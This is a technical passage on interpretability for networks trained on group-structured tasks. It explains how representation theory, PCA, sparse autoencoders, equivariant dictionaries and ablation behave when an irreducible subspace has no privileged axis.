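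Training does not force a network to be symmetric. A hidden layer that was also symmetric under the relabelling by h would need circuits for all 120 versions of a vector such as w, or 3,000 neurons. The networks instead use the full set of corners but only one vector a. In the planes on which Z_n acts by rotation, an orbit can start at any angle, so the restriction is compatible with the evenly spread phases in modular addition.

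### Squaring has no preferred direction

With a squaring activation function, directions inside an irrep are interchangeable in a way they are not with ReLU. He and colleagues prove that, under their approximate loss, training almost always reduces a neuron to a single non-trivial irrep and its complex conjugate.

To describe what remains inside the irrep, let A, B and C be the coefficient matrices of the neuron's left input, right input and output weights. The left input weight for x, for instance, is proportional to the real part of tr(ρ(x)A). He and colleagues prove that all three matrices end up with rank one and that C is a positive multiple of BA. For an irrep of real type, there are therefore unit vectors a, b and c such that, up to positive factors,

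A = abᵀ, B = caᵀ, C = cbᵀ.

The left input weight is then ⟨b, ρ(x)a⟩ and the right input weight is ⟨a, ρ(y)c⟩. Wu and colleagues found the same form with ReLU, where c was −b′.

He et al. tested the theorem on the non-abelian group of 21 elements. In the 20 neurons they display, the weights are concentrated in one conjugate pair of irreps and close to zero elsewhere. Wu et al. wrote such irreps with real matrices and found coefficient matrices of rank about two for complex type and four for quaternionic type. These are the dimensions of the corresponding commutants, so the extra rank follows from writing complex numbers or quaternions as real matrices.

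The theorem does not specify the vectors a, b and c, but He and colleagues' equations suggest how they are distributed. The approximate training dynamics increase an energy to which each irrep contributes

d · tr(C*BA),

where C* is the conjugate transpose of C. For an irrep of real type, let P, Q and R be any three orthogonal matrices, and replace A by PAQᵀ, B by RBPᵀ and C by RCQᵀ. The trace becomes

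tr(QCᵀRᵀ · RBPᵀ · PAQᵀ) = tr(CᵀBA),

so the energy does not change. The length of each set of weights also stays the same. The initial weights are uniform on a sphere, so this replacement leaves their distribution unchanged as well.

Training from the rotated weights therefore ends with Pa, Qb and Rc in place of a, b and c. Since P, Q and R are arbitrary, the final vectors a, b and c should be independent and uniform over all directions, apart from signs that cancel in the weights. For complex irreps, the same argument works with unitary matrices and leaves phases undetermined instead of signs. This is an inference from the energy and the initialisation. It generalises the uniform phases that He and colleagues prove for abelian groups of odd order, and it has the same limits as their proof because it relies on the same approximate loss.

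A wide network with uniformly distributed vectors computes a trace. When we multiply out the square, the only term that involves both inputs is 2⟨b, ρ(x)a⟩⟨a, ρ(y)c⟩. Multiplied by the output weight ⟨b, ρ(z)c⟩ and averaged over independent uniform vectors a, b and c, it becomes

(2/d³) · tr ρ(xyz⁻¹).

The other two terms cancel because each changes sign when c does. This leaves the score that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, in which no direction has a special role.

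Uniform directions are sufficient but not necessary, because the calculation uses only the averages of aaᵀ, bbᵀ and ccᵀ, and any orthonormal basis gives the same averages. In the standard irrep of S_5, for example, a, b and c could each run through the same four perpendicular axes, with both c and −c included, for a total of 128 neurons. These axes could point in any direction.

With ReLU, the energy does depend on the directions. Let s = ρ(x)⁻¹b and t = ρ(y)c. The neuron's total input is ⟨a, s + t⟩, and its output weight for the correct answer xy is ⟨s, t⟩. Early in training, the corresponding energy is therefore the average of

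⟨s, t⟩ · φ(⟨a, s + t⟩)

as s and t run through the orbits of b and c, where φ is the activation function. For squaring, the average is 2/d² for every choice of unit vectors, because the average of ssᵀ over any orbit is I/d.

For the standard irrep of S_5, we take a to be the unit vector along w and consider two choices of b and c. In the first, b is a simplex corner and c is the negative of a corner. In the second, both are differences such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2.

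| Activation function | Energy with corners | Energy with differences |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| ReLU | 0.071 | 0.044 |

With the corners in place, the ReLU energy is also largest when the entries of a are equally spaced. ReLU can thus favour the directions in the coset neurons from early in training, before the network has a complete circuit. This comparison does not prove that training ends at those directions, since it covers only two orbits and a single neuron.

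The two kinds of network also seem to favour different irreps. In He and colleagues' experiments on S_4, neurons learned higher-dimensional irreps more often. He and colleagues attribute this to the initial weights, in which the typical squared size of a coefficient matrix is proportional to the dimension of its irrep. In the ReLU networks trained on S_5, the largest irrep never appeared. However, the experiments differed in how they limited the size of the weights as well as in activation function. He and colleagues kept each neuron's weights at a fixed length, while the ReLU networks were trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

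The input encoding can also privilege directions. In all these experiments, each group element had its own input. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study a more general encoding in *Sequential Group Composition*. A fixed list of |G| numbers represents the identity, and rearrangements of the list represent the other elements. They prove that two-layer networks with very small initial weights learn one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on the list's group Fourier transform.

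For each irrep, this transform is a d×d matrix. If the list has a 1 for the identity element and 0 elsewhere, the matrix is the identity matrix, which scales all directions equally. Other lists can give a matrix that stretches some directions more than others. A network trained with such an encoding could therefore favour particular directions inside an irrep because of its inputs, even with a squaring activation function.

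## What PCA, sparse dictionaries and ablation find in such a subspace

For a small network trained on a known group, an analyst can compare the weights with formulas. For larger networks, analysts rely on general methods that search the activations for directions, or delete a direction and measure what changes. These methods return a result even when a subspace has no natural axis, so we need to know what determines that result.

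### Principal components with equal variances

PCA returns the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered by variance. With invariant data, every direction in an irreducible subspace is an eigenvector with the same variance. But the variances in a finite sample are almost never exactly equal, so the software still returns a definite list of axes.

In *The curse of isotropy*, Szwagier and Pennec (2023) drew 25 samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances and ran PCA on each. The resulting axes were spread evenly over all directions. Larger samples don't make the axes any more consistent from one sample to the next.

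Szwagier and Pennec decide whether two neighbouring eigenvalues ℓ_1 > ℓ_2 count as different by comparing a Gaussian model with two variances to one with a single shared variance, penalising the extra parameters. The result depends only on the relative gap (ℓ_1 − ℓ_2)/ℓ_1 and the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, they recommend treating two eigenvalues as equal if the gap is below 21%. All but one of the classical datasets they checked had at least one such pair, and these pairs also occurred among the largest eigenvalues, whose axes researchers usually interpret.

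### Four categories with unequal frequencies

Suppose each input belongs to one of four categories and a network stores category i as e_i − (1,1,1,1)/4, a vector in the irrep V of S_4. If p is the vector of category frequencies, the covariance matrix is diag(p) − ppᵀ. When the frequencies are equal, all three eigenvalues on V are 0.25, so PCA doesn't favor any orthonormal basis of V over another.

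Now let the frequencies be 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying (3, −1, −1, −1) by the covariance matrix gives (0.96, −0.32, −0.32, −0.32), so this vector has eigenvalue 0.32. Every zero-sum vector whose first entry is 0 has eigenvalue 0.2. The first principal component is therefore (3, −1, −1, −1)/√12, which compares category 1 with the other three.

This axis reflects real structure in the data, because the unequal frequencies reduce the symmetry from S_4 to the S_3 that fixes category 1. PCA's other two axes span a plane that is irreducible under S_3, so they are still arbitrary.

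If category 1 has frequency q and the others share the rest equally, the variance is (4/3)q(1 − q) along the special axis and (1 − q)/3 along any direction in the plane, so the ratio of the first to the second is 4q.

| Frequency of category 1 | Variance along (3, −1, −1, −1)/√12 | Variance in the perpendicular plane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.243 | 0.253 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.26 | 0.257 | 0.247 |
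| 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.200 |

With unlimited data, PCA returns the same first axis at 0.26 as at 0.40, although the data are almost symmetric at 0.26. At 0.24 the same axis comes last, and the first two components are arbitrary. By Szwagier and Pennec's formula, one needs about 200 samples to detect the gap at 0.40 and about 57,000 to detect it at 0.26. (The formula assumes Gaussian data, so these numbers are only a rough guide for categories.)

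Sampling noise can look like broken symmetry. If the categories are equally frequent but a sample of 100 inputs contains 28 from category 1 and 24 from each of the others, PCA again returns (3, −1, −1, −1)/√12. In the next sample, a different category may be the most frequent.

### Methods that use more than second moments

When all variances are equal, a method can still use higher moments such as the kurtosis. For four equally frequent categories, take a unit vector α_1w1 + α_2w2 + α_3w3, where w1, w2 and w3 are the basis that S_4 permutes up to sign. Multiplying out gives the kurtosis along this vector as

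3 − 2(α_1⁴ + α_2⁴ + α_3⁴).

The kurtosis is lowest, at 1, along the lines through w1, w2 and w3, and highest along the four lines through the categories. It is also stationary along the six lines that compare two categories. These are the 13 isolated lines of V, and the kurtosis is stationary nowhere else.

Some versions of independent component analysis (ICA) look for perpendicular directions whose kurtosis is as far as possible from the Gaussian value of 3. Here they would return w1, w2 and w3, each of which compares two categories with the other two. Any two of these coordinates are independent, but together they determine the third, so the three are not independent features. A method that looks for high kurtosis would return the four category lines. S_4 permutes the lines in each set, and which set a method returns depends on its criterion.

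A sparse autoencoder gives each dictionary direction, or latent, a non-negative coefficient. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty, often the sum of these coefficients. If a unit direction points at a category, the penalty for that category is √3/2, or about 0.87. If the dictionary contains only w1, w2, w3 and their negatives, the penalty is 1.5. Training should therefore produce a dictionary containing the four category directions.

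With three independent bits, the same preference gives a worse description. A corner of the cube has a penalty of 3 if the dictionary follows the bit axes, but only √3 (about 1.73) if one of its directions points to that corner. Given enough latents, the penalty is therefore lower for a dictionary with eight directions, one for each combination of bits, than for one that follows the bit axes.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains how the sparsity penalty creates axes. Without it, multiplying the coefficients by any invertible matrix and the dictionary by its inverse gives the same reconstruction. A penalty on each coefficient separately rules out all of these changes except reordering the coefficients and flipping their signs.

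### Sparse dictionaries on a sphere

If the activations are uniform over a sphere, rotating a whole dictionary produces another that is equally good, so no particular set of directions is privileged. A larger dictionary does better, however, because extra directions lower the sum of the coefficients needed for reconstruction. For an exact reconstruction of a unit vector using an orthonormal basis and its negatives, that sum averages 1.5 in three dimensions and about 1.70 in four. Adding directions brings it closer to its minimum of 1, so the best dictionary covers the sphere with latents that each respond to a small patch.

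Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this tiling in experiments. On a circle, dozens of latents continued to reduce the loss. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. They worry that a large dictionary could use its latents to tile a common sphere and miss rarer features. In one simulation with a single common feature of this kind, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, though they leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way.

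Tiling depended on all the points having the same length. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents in d dimensions. They think the dictionary had learned a basis, with one latent for each direction and one for its opposite. A possible reason is that a latent switches on above a fixed threshold. On a sphere, the patch where it switches on has a fixed size, but when lengths vary, the patch is wider for longer vectors. The basis would still not be privileged, because the data look the same after any rotation.

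Results for language models are less tidy. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many latents it took to reconstruct curved features such as days, colours and years. The number was well above the dimension of the space each feature occupies. The dictionaries spread each feature over many overlapping latents, rather than using a compact basis or dividing the features into separate patches.

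Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but this can separate latents that span the same subspace, because their directions can be perpendicular. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, latents from the same feature were easier to identify by how often they were active together than by how similar their directions were.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

One can also build the symmetry into the dictionary. The usual linear picture writes the activation for an input x as ψ(x) = Σ_i z_i(x)D_i, with few nonzero coefficients. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, restate it as

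ψ(gx) = Σ_i z_i(x) ρ(g)D_i.

A symmetry changes the directions but not the coefficients. In the layer that subtracts the mean from four scores, (3, −1, −1, −1) and its three rearrangements then count as one feature. An ordinary dictionary needs four directions for them, while this dictionary needs one direction and the matrices ρ(g), which produce the other three.

Erdogan and Lucic train the two parts separately. The autoencoder learns to use the same coefficients for every transformed version of an input and to reconstruct the activation for one chosen version. A matrix M learns to map an image's activation to the activation for the same image after a quarter-turn, so M² represents a half-turn. If the group includes flips, a second matrix handles those.

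The paper tests quarter-turns alone (C4) and quarter-turns with flips (D4), whose real irreps have at most two dimensions. It assumes that every group element has the form g^p h^q for two fixed elements g and h, which isn't true of S_4. Every permutation of four objects returns to the identity within four repetitions, so products of this form give at most 16 of the 24 permutations, and a third matrix would be necessary.

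Whether a single matrix can describe a rotation depends on the network. In the table, R² is the share of variance in the rotated activations that a prediction accounts for. The last column excludes the share that predicting no change would already account for.

| Network (quarter-turns) | R² with learned M | R² if nothing changes | Share of the change that M explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
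| Fully connected autoencoder, shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Galaxy classifier | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Blood-cell model | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

Erdogan and Lucic read the high R² values as support for linear transformations. The last column supports this reading for the two small autoencoders. But in the galaxy and blood-cell models, one fixed matrix leaves more than half of a rotation's effect unexplained, so representation theory only partly describes these models.

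To test whether the features were useful, they trained classifiers to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the synthetic images of shapes, and scored them by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. For the group of quarter-turns, with four active latents per input and eight latents kept for each question, the best ordinary dictionary scored 0.72 on whether a shape was present, and the best equivariant one scored 0.78. On whether a shape was present in a given orientation, the scores were 0.64 and 0.80. An equivariant dictionary scored highest in 79 of the 80 combinations of question type, group, sparsity and number of latents kept.

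The known rotation may explain the larger gain on orientation. The coefficients don't encode the orientation, so restoring the original activation requires the right power of M. If the known rotation supplies that power, the classifier receives information that an ordinary dictionary would have to extract from the activation.

On the vision transformer, the galaxies and the blood cells, the equivariant dictionaries gave better classifiers but generally worse reconstructions. The same happened on artificial data with known features, where the equivariant dictionaries recovered the true directions better once there were many features. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has found useful features. When they chose the reference version of each feature at random, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was between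 0.73 and 0.88, so the method did not depend heavily on that choice.

### Deleting one axis

Ablation means removing part of an activation to see whether the network depends on it. To remove the axis of a unit vector a, we replace x with x − ⟨a, x⟩a. In a d-dimensional irrep with invariant data, this removes 1/d of the variance for any axis, but the effect on the output can vary a lot from axis to axis.

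Suppose that, in the example with four equally frequent categories, the next layer selects the category with the largest entry. Deleting w1 changes category 1 from (3, −1, −1, −1)/4 to (½, −½, 0, 0), and the layer still selects category 1. Deleting u1 instead changes it to (1, 1, −1, −1)/4, where the entries for categories 1 and 2 tie for largest, so the selection rule no longer separates them.

| Deleted axis | Effect | Accuracy with random choice between ties |
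|---|---|---|
| w1 = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | All four categories remain correct | 100% |
| u2 = (1, 1, −2, 0)/√6 | Category 3 ties with 1 and 2 | 83% |
| u3 = (1, 1, 1, −3)/√12 | Category 4 ties with all the others | 81% |
| u1 = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | Categories 1 and 2 tie | 75% |

Together, w1, w2 and w3 carry everything the network stores about the category, but deleting any one of them alone doesn't affect accuracy. An analyst who deleted only w1 might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that part of the subspace.

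Deleting an axis also breaks the symmetry. The group does not preserve the remaining subspace, so a later permutation can make the deleted coordinate nonzero again. For example, deleting u1 from category 1 leaves (1, 1, −1, −1)/4. The swap (13) then turns this into (−1, 1, 1, −1)/4, whose coordinate along u1 is about −0.35. If we swap first, we get category 3, and deleting u1 leaves it unchanged.

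Averaging over the group removes the dependence on the axis, but averaging the ablations gives a different result from averaging the accuracies. The projection aaᵀ averages to (1/d)·I over the group, so the averaged ablation multiplies every activation by 1 − 1/d. In V, this shrinks every activation to two-thirds of its length and changes no answers. If we instead delete each of the six lines in the orbit of u1 in turn and average the accuracies, we get 75%. The results differ because choosing the largest entry is not a linear operation.

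Deleting the whole irreducible subspace is better because this operation commutes with every symmetry. In the example, it leaves the zero vector for every category and reduces accuracy to 25%. Chughtai and colleagues ran this kind of test when they removed the 16-dimensional part of a network trained on S_5.

Another option is to replace x with ρ(g)x and check whether the output changes as if g had acted on the input. This produces only activations that some input could also produce. Changing a single coordinate can produce activations that no input would, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering a model through one latent often works badly.

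### Quantities that do not depend on the basis

Several measurements avoid the choice of axes altogether. One is the projector onto the subspace. For an irrep U of real type, it is

P = (d/|G|) Σ_g tr(ρ_U(g)) ρ(g),

where ρ_U is the irrep and ρ is the action on the whole activation space. For S_4 on R^4 and U = V, this is the matrix that subtracts the mean. If U occurs several times, P projects onto all its copies together, so it doesn't require a choice between them either.

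The trace of ρ(g) is also the same in every basis, but the inner products between activations are the same only across orthonormal bases. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates that preserve them. The table applies this idea to the four categories and adds the trace.

| Quantity | Changes of coordinates that preserve it | Value for four equally frequent categories |
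|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the span | Any invertible linear map | 3 |
| Trace of ρ(g) on V | Any invertible linear map | 1 for every swap |
| Ratios of the variances | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | 1 : 1 : 1 |
| Inner products between activations | Rotations and reflections | 3/4 within a category, −1/4 between two |
| Sum of absolute coordinates | Reordering axes and changing signs | For category 4: 0.87 along u1, u2, u3 and 1.5 along w1, w2, w3 |

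Architecture can rule out some of these measurements. A transformer's attention compares queries and keys only through their inner products. If we multiply every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by the inverse of Λᵀ, the model computes the same function, but the angles between keys can change. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that these angles describe a particular set of weights rather than the function the model computes. The trace and the span remain meaningful in this case.

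### Nearly symmetric data

Natural data are rarely exactly symmetric. Szwagier and Pennec took 500 patches of 8×8 pixels from photographs of flowers, subtracted each patch's mean, and fitted a model in which the first two dimensions share one variance and the next three share another. This model scored better on their criterion than one in which all five variances differ. The individual components were hard to interpret, but patterns drawn from each group formed families of smooth images that turned into one another under rotation.

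Rotational symmetry alone would not force the three variances to be equal, because rotations of the plane have no three-dimensional real irreps. The variances may have differed by too little to detect with 500 patches. Equal variances suggest that PCA axes are unreliable, but they don't prove that a subspace is irreducible.

A small departure from symmetry can also greatly affect learning. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained a kernel method, which learns features without a neural network, on addition modulo 61. The training set contained every pair of numbers except those of the form (a, a), so swapping the two inputs left it unchanged. With a Gaussian kernel, accuracy on the missing pairs was 0%. Moving one random pair out of the training set broke the symmetry and raised test accuracy to 98%. With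 a quadratic kernel, 200 pairs had to move before accuracy reached 91%, so the effect of a small asymmetry depends on the method as well as the data.

### What repeated training runs can show

Yao and colleagues argue that a geometric property found in one trained network must recur across random seeds and training runs before anyone attributes it to more than that run. Testing whether the network itself favours an axis therefore requires training a new network, because training a new dictionary on the same network tests only the dictionary.

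Dictionaries often fail the first test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, partly explain this. In artificial data with multidimensional features, dictionaries could recover the same subspace each time but divide it into different latents. But in real models, many unstable latents responded to rare surface forms of the text and contributed little to the reconstruction, so instability by itself is weak evidence for an irrep.

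To test an irreducible subspace, one can first check that it recurs across runs and then compare the axes found within it. The squared cosine between axes from two runs averages 1/d if each run chooses its axis independently and uniformly from all directions, but also if each independently picks a random line from the same finite orbit. For example, two random picks from the four category lines in V have a squared cosine of 1 in a quarter of cases and 1/9 in the rest, which averages 1/3. Because the average is the same either way, the analyst has to look at the whole distribution of angles, where a few repeated values suggest a finite orbit and a continuous spread suggests an arbitrary choice.

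The coset neurons in networks trained on S_5 suggest that the five corners of the simplex should be the same across runs, while the shared vector a should vary.

If the same single axis recurs in every run, something other than the group determines it. Unequal input frequencies could be the cause, which an analyst can test by retraining with all frequencies equal. The activation function could also be the cause. Bird trained small image autoencoders whose activation function acted along directions other than the neuron axes. After training, activations clustered around those directions and not around the neuron axes.

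Shared axes may also help a network perform its task. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports on 180 image classifiers, some trained to match the axes of a reference network and some to avoid them. In every layer tested, the networks that matched the reference were more accurate. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to non-linear activation functions, which would make some axes recur across runs even if the task were symmetric across all directions.
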